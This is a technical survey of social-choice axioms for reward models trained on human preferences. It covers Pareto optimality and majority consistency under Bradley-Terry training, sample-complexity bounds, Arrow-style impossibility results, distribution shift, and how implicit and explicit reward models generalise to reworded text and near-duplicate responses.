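Bradley-Terry training can violate Pareto optimality even when the directions of comparisons are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen if the length of a comparison depends on its direction, even in two dimensions with two groups of voters. They completed this proof with help from GPT-6.

The construction uses two groups with almost opposite preferences. Measure directions as angles from the horizontal, and suppose 55% of voters have a vector at 45° and 45% have one at 224°. A voter prefers every direction within 90° of their own vector, so the only directions both groups prefer are those between 134° and 135°. If all comparisons have length 1, the fitted vector is at about 49°, so the directions within 90° of it extend to about 139° and include the ones both groups prefer.

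The fitted vector moves to about 42° if the comparisons are stretched so that their lengths trace an ellipse, with vertical ones twice as long as horizontal ones, while their directions remain uniform. A given vertical entry in $\theta$ then produces larger margins on the long comparisons, so training makes that entry smaller. The fitted vector now prefers directions only up to 132° and reverses every preference that the two groups share.

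The violation affects comparisons to which the voters are nearly indifferent, since at least one group's margin is below 0.01 per unit of length. It also depends on the exact combination of lengths and frequencies. If vertical comparisons are twice as long as horizontal ones and four times as frequent, and the frequency of every other direction is also proportional to its squared length, the fitted vector returns to about 50° and preserves the shared preferences.

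This happens because such data are a stretched copy of uniform data. If each difference vector is $Au$, where $u$ is uniform on the unit sphere and $A$ is an invertible matrix, then

$$\langle\theta, Au\rangle = \langle A^{\!\top}\theta, u\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad \langle v_i, Au\rangle = \langle A^{\!\top}v_i, u\rangle.$$

Training on the stretched data is equivalent to training on uniform data with transformed vectors, and Pareto optimality in either problem implies it in the other. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem therefore extends to any linear stretching of their ideal data. Their paper mentions a different extension, in which lengths vary at random but follow the same bounded distribution for every direction and voter.

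### Majority consistency over all directions

Hollender and Kraiczy extend pairwise majority consistency in the same way. A parameter vector satisfies the extended axiom if it gives a positive margin to every direction that more than half of the voters prefer. A voting rule satisfies the axiom if it returns such a vector whenever one exists. They prove that loss-based rules with a strictly convex loss violate the axiom even with uniform directions and equal lengths.

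The explicit solution for the Bradley-Terry loss makes the failure easy to see. Suppose some voters have the vector $(1,0)$ and the rest have $(0,1)$. The larger group prefers exactly the directions that its own vector prefers, so the axiom requires the output to point along that vector. Training averages the two vectors instead:

| Share of voters with (1, 0) | Direction required by majority consistency | Direction found by Bradley-Terry training | Comparisons on which training opposes the majority |
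|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | (1, 0) | (0.90, 0.10) | 3.5% |
| 60% | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.40) | 18.7% |
| 51% | (1, 0) | (0.51, 0.49) | 24.4% |
| 49% | (0, 1) | (0.49, 0.51) | 24.4% |

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here. When the larger group shrinks from 51% to 49%, the direction the axiom requires turns by 90°, while the fitted direction barely moves. They note that interpolating between the two groups would be preferable in many applications.

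Majority consistency over all directions can also be impossible to satisfy. Take three voters with equal weight whose vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For any three margins, some direction gives the voters those margins, so there are directions with margins $(1, 1, -5)$, $(1, -5, 1)$ and $(-5, 1, 1)$. Two of the three voters prefer each of these directions, so a vector that satisfies the axiom must give all three directions, and therefore their sum, a positive margin. But the voters' margins on the sum are $(-3, -3, -3)$, so the axiom also requires a negative margin there. No parameter vector can meet both requirements, and the axiom therefore doesn't restrict what the voting rule returns. The same argument works for any larger number of independent voters with equal weight. For a few principles in a large embedding, majority consistency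 over all directions thus either makes the rule follow a principle with more than half of the weight or, apart from exact ties, requires nothing.

On a finite list of candidates, the axiom can still constrain the outcome, because the list may not contain the directions that produce the contradiction. Pareto optimality extends to all directions much better, because linear voters who all prefer each of two directions also all prefer their sum, so their shared preferences can never contradict each other.

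### From ideal data to real data

The positive theorem depends on conditions that ordinary preference datasets do not meet. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* objects that the theorem requires control over how developers sample comparisons. This is less of an obstacle when the voters are written principles, since an AI judge can easily compare the same two responses under each principle. Human annotators rarely all judge the same pair.

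Linear voters are a stronger assumption. Hollender and Kraiczy call this assumption a simplification and base it on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their embeddings. Wojtowicz and colleagues respond to a similar worry by arguing that preferences only need to be linear in the chosen features, so a developer can add features until they are. But each added feature adds a dimension that the comparisons have to cover.

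The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding. If developers train the embedding along with the reward, the comparison directions change during training, and data that were balanced at the start may not stay balanced. Dong and colleagues also prove that joint training is not guaranteed to find a good embedding.

Full coverage is the hardest condition to meet. A finite sample only approximates the uniform distribution, so the fitted vector will generally fall outside the span of a few voters' vectors and violate the strict axiom somewhere. The number of comparisons needed to keep the error small is an open question, and Hollender and Kraiczy name explicit sampling bounds as a natural next step. The compared answers to the same prompt must also vary in every dimension. Otherwise the comparisons leave part of the parameter vector undetermined, as in the example with a number that describes only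 the prompt.

Hollender and Kraiczy conclude that developers should work on the data and keep the usual training method. They suggest several steps:

- Scale every difference vector to the same length before computing the loss. This leaves the voters' preferences unchanged. Xie and colleagues' correction for distance is similar in spirit.
- Examine the scaled differences with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, to see which directions are over- or under-represented.
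- Give more weight to comparisons in rare directions.
- Collect new comparisons where reweighting is not enough, ideally by choosing the most informative pairs.

They have not tested these steps on a reward model. Reweighting cannot supply a direction that no pair in the data has. An imbalance is not always harmful. Stretched data can look very uneven in a principal component analysis and still preserve every shared preference, provided the lengths and frequencies match.

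It is also unclear what balanced data would mean for text. If a developer multiplies one entry of every embedding by ten and divides the matching parameter by ten, every reward stays the same, but directions that were spread uniformly now bunch together. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether an embedding space has any meaningful standard of uniformity, and whether guarantees should instead reflect the comparisons that matter in an application.

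## Guarantees that hold on average over prompts from one distribution

Pareto optimality over all comparison directions treats a direction that never occurs in use the same as one that occurs every day. A weaker guarantee weights each comparison by how often it occurs. It requires the reward model to agree with people on most prompts like those in the training data, with high probability over the developers' sample of prompts and people. Statistical learning theory, which studies when a pattern in a sample holds for the population behind it, provides guarantees of this form. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) applies it to voting.

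### Voting on a sample of issues

Qiu's model has a possibly infinite set of issues, each with $N$ outcomes for people to rank, such as $N$ responses to one prompt. A probability distribution over the issues represents how much each one matters. To build the dataset, a developer repeatedly draws an issue from this distribution and a person from the population, then records how that person ranks the outcomes. The dataset therefore doesn't need every person's ranking of every issue.

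A rule then uses the sample to choose an output from a limited class. Each output ranks the outcomes of every issue, including issues outside the sample. For a reward model, the class consists of the rankings that some setting of its parameters can produce.

The simplest case has two responses per issue. Let $U(C)$ be the chance that a random person, asked about a random issue, prefers the response that output $C$ ranks first. Let $\hat U(C)$ be the share of the $n$ sampled judgements that match $C$. Qiu's first theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

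$$|\hat U(C) - U(C)| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every allowed } C,$$

provided that

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\, V\Big(\log V + \log\frac1\varepsilon + \log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $V$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is.

The bound has to cover all allowed outputs at once because the rule picks its output based on how well it fits the sample. That output's agreement with the sample tends to be higher than its agreement on new prompts from the same distribution, and the gap can be larger when the class is more flexible. For a single output chosen before the data is collected, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that doesn't involve $V$.

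Qiu applies the theorem to majority vote, which here means choosing the allowed output that matches the most sampled judgements. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen output's agreement with the population is within $2\varepsilon$ of the highest that any allowed output achieves. The chosen output matches the sample at least as well as the population's best output does. But the chosen output's agreement may be up to $\varepsilon$ lower in the population than in the sample, and the best output's may be up to $\varepsilon$ higher, so the gap between them is at most $2\varepsilon$.

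Bradley-Terry training does not maximise the number of matches, so the corollary does not apply to it. In the earlier two-prompt example, where Bradley-Terry training reversed the unanimous preference on one prompt, majority vote would have found a vector that ranks the responses to both prompts correctly. For the Bradley-Terry fit, the theorem guarantees only that a fit matching half of a large sample will also match about half of the population's judgements. Majority vote may be hard to compute for a large model, and Qiu does not study this problem.

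### How much data the bound needs

The VC dimension is the largest number of issues on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Linear rewards with a one-number embedding have VC dimension 1, because they can rank any single pair either way, but the ranking of one pair then determines the ranking of every other. With an embedding of $d$ numbers, the VC dimension is $d$ if the comparison directions span the whole space.

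Scores that can be set freely for $n$ responses to one prompt have VC dimension $n-1$, because any larger set of pairs contains a loop, and no ranking can make each response in a loop beat the next. Over infinitely many prompts, such scores have infinite VC dimension, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Similarly, under Qiu's bound for issues with more than two outcomes, the required sample grows in proportion to the number of issues if the outputs can rank every issue independently, so judgements about some prompts do not reduce the number needed for others.

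For a given class, the amount of data depends mainly on the target error. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, gives the best possible rates for learning yes-or-no answers. The sample has to grow as $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ in general, but only as $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ if some allowed function fits all the data perfectly. For an embedding of 768 numbers, leaving out the constants and the term for $\delta$, the rates give these sample sizes:

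| Error above the best achievable | General case | Some allowed function fits perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76,800 | 7,680 |
| 5% | 307,200 | 15,360 |
| 2.5% | 1,228,800 | 30,720 |

Halving the gap between a learned function's error and the smallest error any allowed function can reach takes four times as much data in general, but twice as much if that smallest error is zero. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) settles the rates between these two cases, which depend on the smallest error.

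Disagreement among people rules out the faster rate, because no ranking can match two people who contradict each other. If two random people agree on a random comparison 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, no reward model can match more than about 84% of individual judgements.

The bounds are far too loose for large neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that a network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers of units such as ReLUs has a VC dimension of order $WL\log W$. The bound therefore requires more comparisons than the network has weights, but Xie and colleagues trained reward models with tens of thousands of weights per comparison. According to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), such bounds on the error typically exceed 100% for deep networks, even though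 the networks do well on new data. Researchers have obtained informative bounds for GPT-2 and LLaMA2, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that these apply to compressed or otherwise modified versions of the models.

A held-out test is an easier way for a developer to get a guarantee that holds only on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 fresh comparisons are enough to measure a finished model's agreement with people to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, however large the model is. The same approach works for unanimous preferences if the developer can find pairs on which everyone agrees. If the model reverses none of 3,000 such pairs drawn at random, the developer can be 95% confident that it reverses fewer than 0.1% of all such pairs. Both results apply only to prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts.

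### Axioms that hold with high probability

Ordinary Pareto optimality can be impossible to satisfy when the class of outputs is limited. Qiu gives an example with two issues, where every allowed output must give the same answer to both. If everyone wants "yes" on the first and "no" on the second, every allowed output contradicts a unanimous preference on one issue.

Probabilistic Pareto efficiency avoids this problem by comparing allowed outputs that differ on a single issue. Suppose that $C$ and $C'$ differ only in how they order two responses to one prompt, and that everyone prefers the order in $C$. The rule must then avoid $C'$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-\alpha n}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that can depend on $C$ and $C'$. (Qiu's printed formula lacks the minus sign.)

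Majority vote with two responses per prompt satisfies this axiom. $C$ matches every sampled judgement that $C'$ matches, and it also matches every judgement about the disputed prompt. Majority vote can therefore return $C'$ only if the sample doesn't contain that prompt. If the prompt has probability $q$, a sample of $n$ judgements misses it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a prompt with a one in a million probability, this is about 90% with 100,000 judgements and falls to 1% only with 4.6 million. The axiom therefore gives little assurance about a prompt until the sample is large enough to be likely to contain it, which limits its use for prompts that nobody has judged.

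Probabilistic Pareto efficiency also permits some reversals on prompts in the sample. When every pair of candidates is an issue and the reward is linear, majority vote becomes the linear version of the Kemeny rule. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, this rule reverses a preference that all six voters share. An output that corrected only that pair would have to meet all seven conditions in their cycle, which is impossible. Since no such output is allowed, the axiom does not count the reversal as a violation.

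With enough issues, the axiom can stop constraining linear rewards. Two parameter vectors that point in different directions give opposite rankings for a wedge of comparison directions. If the issues include directions in every part of the embedding space, any two allowed outputs differ on infinitely many issues, and the axiom applies only to outputs that differ on exactly one.

### Two impossibility theorems

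Arrow's theorem states that no voting rule for three or more options satisfies all of Pareto optimality, non-dictatorship and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Non-dictatorship means that no single voter always decides the outcome. Independence means that the order of two options depends only on how voters compare those two.

Bradley-Terry training with free scores violates independence because it follows the Borda count. In the earlier example with five annotators, a has a Borda score of 0.6 and b has 0.7. Suppose the two annotators who rank b, c, a switch to b, a, c. Then a's score rises to 0.8 while b's stays at 0.7, so a overtakes b even though no annotator changed their preference between the two.

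Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for rules that see only a sample. Non-dictatorship holds automatically, because the data do not record who made which judgement. Besides probabilistic Pareto efficiency, the theorem uses two axioms, which must hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially as the sample grows:

| Axiom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Weak probabilistic independence | two populations differ on only one issue, and the same share of each prefers $c$ to $c'$ on that issue | the rule orders $c$ and $c'$ the same way for both |
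| Weak probabilistic convergence | the population is not split exactly in half between $c$ and $c'$ | the rule settles on one order of $c$ and $c'$ |

The convergence axiom rules out indecisive rules, whose answer would keep varying from sample to sample even when the population has a clear preference.

By the weak impossibility theorem, no rule satisfies all three axioms for every population if each issue has at least three outcomes and the rule may return any combination of rankings. To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks and has everyone within a block vote alike. An odd number of blocks cannot tie, so by the convergence axiom the rule settles on a definite ranking as the sample grows. It then behaves like an ordinary voting rule with one voter per block, so Arrow's theorem applies.

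The strong theorem covers cases where the allowed outputs are limited to some class, such as those of a parametric reward model. For a given issue, Qiu calls the order $u$ above $v$ *privileged* if, whenever an allowed output ranks $v$ above $u$, swapping the two and leaving everything else alone gives another allowed output. The issue is *cyclically privileged* if privileged orders form a loop through at least three outcomes, as when $u$ above $v$, $v$ above $w$, and $w$ above $u$ are all privileged. Qiu's lemmas imply that the outcomes in such a loop can take any order among themselves without changing the rest of the output.

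Qiu illustrates the idea with a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for each of three defendants. Two are accused of burglary, and the jury cannot fairly punish the smaller theft more harshly than the larger one, so its options for one depend on its decision about the other. The third is accused of an unrelated fraud. The jury can rank the three outcomes for that defendant in any order without affecting the burglary cases, which makes the fraud case cyclically privileged.

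The strong versions of independence and convergence apply only to pairs of outcomes for which both orders are privileged. If at least one issue is cyclically privileged, no rule satisfies both of these axioms and probabilistic Pareto efficiency for every population. Free scores make at least one issue cyclically privileged whenever a prompt has three or more responses, so the theorem applies to the idealised reward models of the per-prompt analysis.

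Shared parameters can remove the conflict by weakening what the axioms require. With the earlier one-number embeddings of a, b and c (2, 1 and 0), a linear reward can produce only the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, ties aside. Swapping a and c turns one into the other, but swapping a and b gives a ranking that is not allowed, so no loop of three exists. A rule that chooses between the two rankings by majority vote on a and c satisfies all three axioms, but it puts b second even if every voter ranks b first. This does not violate the axioms because no allowed ranking puts b first.

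Qiu also proves a partial converse. For any pattern of arrows without a loop of three or more, some class of outputs with at least those arrows has a rule that satisfies all three axioms. It is not known whether every class without such loops has such a rule.

### Errors that fall on one topic

An average guarantee limits how many comparisons a reward model gets wrong without limiting where the errors fall. Suppose prompts come from 20 equally common topics, one of which is medicine, and people agree unanimously on every comparison. These two reward models have the same average error:

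| Model | Error on medical prompts (5% of the total) | Error on all other prompts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors concentrated | 100% | 0% | 5% |

The second model reverses every unanimous preference about medicine, and a 5% bound on the average error cannot rule it out. Guaranteeing at most 5% error on medical prompts through the average alone would require a bound of 0.25%, which is 20 times smaller. Reaching that bound takes 400 times as much data at the general rate and 20 times as much at the faster one.

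Testing the model separately on medical prompts requires far fewer prompts, since a sample of the usual size from that topic would reveal the failure. A developer can test every topic on a list this way, but not a topic that nobody thought to include. Dividing the prompts into smaller and smaller groups eventually means giving a separate guarantee for each prompt, as the original axioms do.

Because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, its errors are likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of comparison. Suppose all voters have the same parameter vector and the comparison directions are uniform. A linear reward whose vector is 9° off then ranks 5% of comparisons wrongly. These are all the comparisons whose directions fall between the two vectors' dividing planes, whatever the prompt. The damage is limited because the voters' margin on these comparisons is at most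 16% of the largest margin possible for a comparison vector of the same length. If real preferences are not linear, this limit is not guaranteed.

### When deployment prompts differ from the sample

When a model's errors are concentrated on one type of prompt, a change in the mix of prompts can raise its average error. If medical prompts make up 5% of the data but 50% of the prompts in deployment, the second model's average error rises from 5% to 50%, while the first model's stays at 5%.

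Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage from such a change. They assume a single true reward between 0 and 1, so their result concerns errors in the score and leaves aside how to combine conflicting preferences. Let $e$ be the learned reward minus the true one. The average error in deployment then satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[e]\big| \ \le\ \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\Big(\tfrac{p_{\text{deploy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\Big)^2\Big]}}_{\text{coverage coefficient}} \times \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]},$$

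where $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{deploy}}$ are the probabilities of a prompt-response pair in each setting. The proof rewrites the deployment average as a weighted average over the training distribution and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

In the medical example, the coefficient is about 2.29 if only the mix of topics changes. Suppose the learned score is too high by 1 on every medical response and exactly right elsewhere. Then the second factor is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ and the bound is 0.51. The true average error is 0.5, so the bound is nearly tight for concentrated errors. If the labelled data contained no medical prompts, the coefficient would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

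The coefficient also depends on the responses. Tang and colleagues bound it by the product of two factors, one for changes in prompts and one for changes in the language model. The second factor can grow quickly during RLHF. If training multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(\beta r)$, with rewards between 0 and 1, and then rescales, this factor can be as large as $\cosh(\beta/2)$, which is 1.13 at $\beta = 1$ and 74 at $\beta = 10$. At 74, the bound is informative only if the root-mean-square error in the labelled data is below about 0.014. Halpern and colleagues also warn that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor when developers fit the reward.

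These are worst cases, but accuracy also falls sharply in some tests. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports accuracies of 97–98% on familiar data and 52–56% on data from a different domain, where guessing would score 50%.

Results are better when the data cover the relevant features. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes such coverage and linear rewards, and proves a bound on how far the trained language model falls short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves it, as in Qiu's theorem. The paper cautions that assuming linear rewards could lead developers to underestimate errors in safety-critical uses.

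### Rewards learned before the prompt arrives

Even when a new prompt comes from the same distribution, data about other prompts may carry no information about it. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, construct a case in which any reward learned beforehand does little better than guessing. They assume every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0), and that the true reward function belongs to a known class. The learner sees labelled responses to some prompts, then must choose a good one from several responses that a language model writes to a new prompt.

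In the construction, every prompt has the same $2p+1$ possible responses, in a fixed order. Each prompt has a threshold $s$, where responses 1 to $s$ are good and the later ones are bad. The class contains every combination of thresholds, so learning one prompt's threshold gives no information about another's. Each threshold is a random number from 1 to $2p$, and the language model writes either response $s$, the last good one, or response $s+1$, the first bad one, with equal probability.

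The learned reward must also be 0 or 1 for each response, and training fixes it before the new prompt arrives. Let $h(j)$ be the learned reward for response $j$ to an unseen prompt. Its expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2p}\sum_{s=1}^{2p}\frac{\big(1-h(s)\big)+h(s+1)}{2} \;=\; \frac12 + \frac{h(2p+1)-h(1)}{4p}.$$

The sum gives a minimum error of $1/2 - 1/(4p)$, reached when $h(1)=1$ and $h(2p+1)=0$, whereas Hanneke and colleagues state that the error is at least 1/2. The minimum is 25% for three responses and 47.5% for 21, so their claim is nearly right when the list is long. Choosing whichever of the two responses has the higher learned reward, with ties broken at random, fails equally often.

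The result depends on restricting the learned reward to two values. Without that restriction, a reward of $-j$ for response $j$ ranks the good response above the bad one on every prompt, with no training data. Hanneke and colleagues leave open what real-valued rewards can achieve in general. Since Bradley-Terry reward models are real-valued, the construction is not evidence that they fail on new prompts. It shows that a pass-or-fail score can fail to preserve an ordering that holds for every reward function in the class.

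A second result in the paper applies to every learner, including those with real-valued rewards. It uses the *alignment dimension*, the largest number of response pairs such that, however one response in each pair is labeled good and the other bad, some reward in the class matches the labels. If the learner has $m$ training prompts with $k$ responses each, the training data include responses from at most $mk$ of these pairs. If the alignment dimension is also at least $4mk^2$, then with probability at least 3/4, all $k$ responses to a new prompt come from pairs absent from the data, and the learner's choice is as likely to be bad as good. For some true reward in the class, the expected failure rate is therefore at least 3/8.

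If the alignment dimension is infinite, as it is for free scores over infinitely many prompts, no amount of data is enough for learning. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if the dimension is finite. Their method learns to compare two responses, runs a tournament among the responses to the new prompt and picks the one with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad response is correct, each good response beats all the bad ones, so a bad response cannot have the most wins.

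The alignment dimension can be finite even when the VC dimension of the reward class is infinite. In one example, every prompt has two possible responses, and all reward functions in the class call the first one good but differ freely about the second. The learner needs no data here. It can choose the first response whenever the language model offers it, and otherwise choose the second, which must be good if at least one response on offer is. In general, the learner needs a pattern that connects the better response on one prompt with the better response on another. A linear reward assumes such a pattern. If one parameter vector ranks every good response above every bad one, whichever reward in the class is the true one, the alignment dimension is at most the number of entries in the embedding.

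## How the embedding decides what carries over to new text

A linear reward can rank responses to a new prompt because the embedding maps them into the same vector space as the responses people have compared. The axioms take this embedding as given. Pareto optimality, for example, requires a reward model to rank one response above another if everyone prefers it, whatever vectors the language model computes for the two texts.

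### What one comparison does to an unseen response

Noam Razin, Yong Lin and colleagues work out the effect of a single training step in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They start with a linear reward on a fixed embedding. Suppose training takes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, on a comparison in which $y^+$ beat $y^-$ on prompt $x$. The reward of any response $\bar y$ to any prompt $\bar x$ then changes by

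$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))\big)\,\big\langle \phi(\bar x,\bar y),\ \phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big\rangle.$$

The learning rate and the prediction error, in the first brackets, are the same for every unseen response, so only the inner product varies. The reward rises if the unseen response's embedding has a larger inner product with the winner's embedding than with the loser's. The response's wording affects the reward change only through its embedding.

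Subtracting the changes for two unseen responses gives the change in the margin between them, which is proportional to the inner product of their comparison direction with the training comparison's. In the introductory example, A at $(1,3)$ beat B at $(2,0)$, so the training direction is $(-1,3)$. Suppose every voter has the parameter vector $(2,1)$, training starts from the zero vector, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step produces the vector $(-0.05, 0.15)$, with these effects on three unseen pairs:

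| Comparison direction of the unseen pair | Voters' margin | Change in the model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | +0.15 |
| (3, 1) | 7 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −0.20 |

The last pair moves the wrong way, although the voters are consistent and the training label is correct. More training on the same comparison only lengthens the vector, so the error remains. If the language model had embedded the same texts differently, the step might have helped.

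Plain gradient descent from the zero vector returns a sum of multiples of the training directions. An unseen pair whose direction is at right angles to all of them therefore keeps a margin of zero. If training starts from random weights instead, the pair keeps its initial margin.

When one linear reward ranks every training comparison correctly, many others do too, and the repairs on the training data don't determine which one gradient descent approaches. Razin and colleagues use a known theorem to show that it approaches the direction of the shortest vector that gives every training comparison a margin of at least 1. In the example, this vector is $(-0.1, 0.3)$, which still reverses the voters' preference on the last pair. The shortest vector depends on the geometry of the embedding as well as on what people prefer.

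### Two kinds of reward model trained on the same comparisons

A language model can serve as a reward model without an added layer. Its reward for a response is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model writes $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Razin and colleagues call this an implicit reward model, and the usual kind, with an added layer, an explicit one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains implicit models. Both kinds can start from the same language model and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss on the same comparisons.

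They generalise differently because an implicit model's reward depends more directly on the response's tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. The implicit model's version of the formula multiplies each inner product between the embeddings of two partial texts by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive if the two texts have the same next token. If the next tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, and it is likely to be when each token would also be plausible in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of one phrasing can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase.

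The problem is simplest to see when each response is a single token. With a fixed embedding, a token's log probability is the inner product of its parameter vector and the prompt's embedding, minus a term that is the same for all tokens. That term cancels when the loss subtracts one reward from the other, so training changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in the training responses. Any two other tokens stay tied, and the implicit model's accuracy on them is exactly 50%. An explicit model can rank them correctly if their embeddings are suitably positioned.

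Razin and colleagues first tested this on prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which always won in the training data, and four that disagree. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were 2.2% accurate on the training prompts and 1.9% on new prompts.

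Both kinds of model had ranked every training comparison correctly, so any axiom restricted to those comparisons would hold for both or fail for both. If people judge a paraphrase as they judge the original, the implicit models reversed about 98% of the preferences that they should have carried over. These results were due to the new wording, and new prompts had almost no effect on them.

Razin and colleagues then used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two real datasets. UltraFeedback contains general chat, and RewardMATH contains solutions to mathematical problems. The reworded test for the chat models consists of paraphrases and French and Spanish translations of the test responses. For the maths models, it is a different set of maths problems. These are the average accuracies:

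| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better on reworded text, as the theory predicts. But they still lost nearly 9 points when only the wording or language of the chat responses changed, so an embedding does not fully protect against such changes. Implicit models trained on chat did better on maths and code, for reasons Razin and colleagues do not establish, so neither kind is better for all new text.

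A test by Razin and colleagues counts against the rival explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The test used a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%, but could not write a single correct one.

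The choice of base language model also affects the rewards. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares scores for eight models' responses to 977 prompts, and reports that reward models rank the output of their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. The pattern persists when reward models are grouped by the preference data used to train them. In voting terms, the same ballots can produce different outcomes depending on the base model.

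An embedding may also lack information that people care about. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models' internal representations on six dimensions of preference and finds that the models often capture several of them poorly.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different forms. With free scores, these near-duplicates can change the Borda winner. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts independence of clones, an axiom from voting theory, to rule this out.

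Let $\hat r$ be the reward learned from a list of responses, and $\hat r'$ the reward learned after adding a response $y'$ to the list. A training method is *robust to approximate clones* if for every tolerance $\delta > 0$ there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever $y'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some listed response $y$,

$$|\hat r'(y) - \hat r'(y')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r'(z) - \hat r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ on the original list.}$$

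The axiom requires that near-duplicate responses get nearly the same reward and that adding one barely changes any existing reward. It applies when the win rates in the data match the population's, because otherwise the extra comparisons may add new information.

Unlike Pareto optimality, this axiom requires a distance between responses. Procaccia and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between embeddings and assume that an annotator's rewards for two responses differ by at most a constant times that distance.

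Bradley-Terry training with free scores and a small penalty on large rewards violates the axiom. In the counterexample, 40% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the remaining 30% rank them b, c, a. Choices are somewhat random, with each person picking their first choice over their second 91% of the time. Now add an exact copy of c. Counting a response drawn against itself or its copy as a tie, the average win rates are:

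| Response | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Response b overtakes a because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. Nobody's preferences changed.

The proposed remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response on the list. Training then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both responses. If a, b and c have equal weights, adding an exact copy of c splits c's weight equally between the two, and the weighted win rates stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones.

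They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Three responses are at corners, and the fourth is a near-duplicate of the one at $(1,1)$:

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | none | 0.395 |

The two near-duplicates together have a weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375. Without this weighting, their share of the list would have risen from a third to a half.

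In a small case study by Procaccia and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A neural network trained in the usual way gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, it gave the highest average reward to art. With weighted training, the averages stayed roughly the same after the addition. The researchers built this case to show the problem and draw no conclusion about how often it arises in practice.

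Halpern and colleagues read the theorem as a guarantee for the aggregation step on one prompt. The definition fixes a prompt and a finite list of responses, and the proof assumes that training can set each response's score freely. The embedding affects only the weights. This guarantee covers the rewards of the listed responses when a near-duplicate is added to the list, but it does not establish how a shared function scores responses to another prompt.

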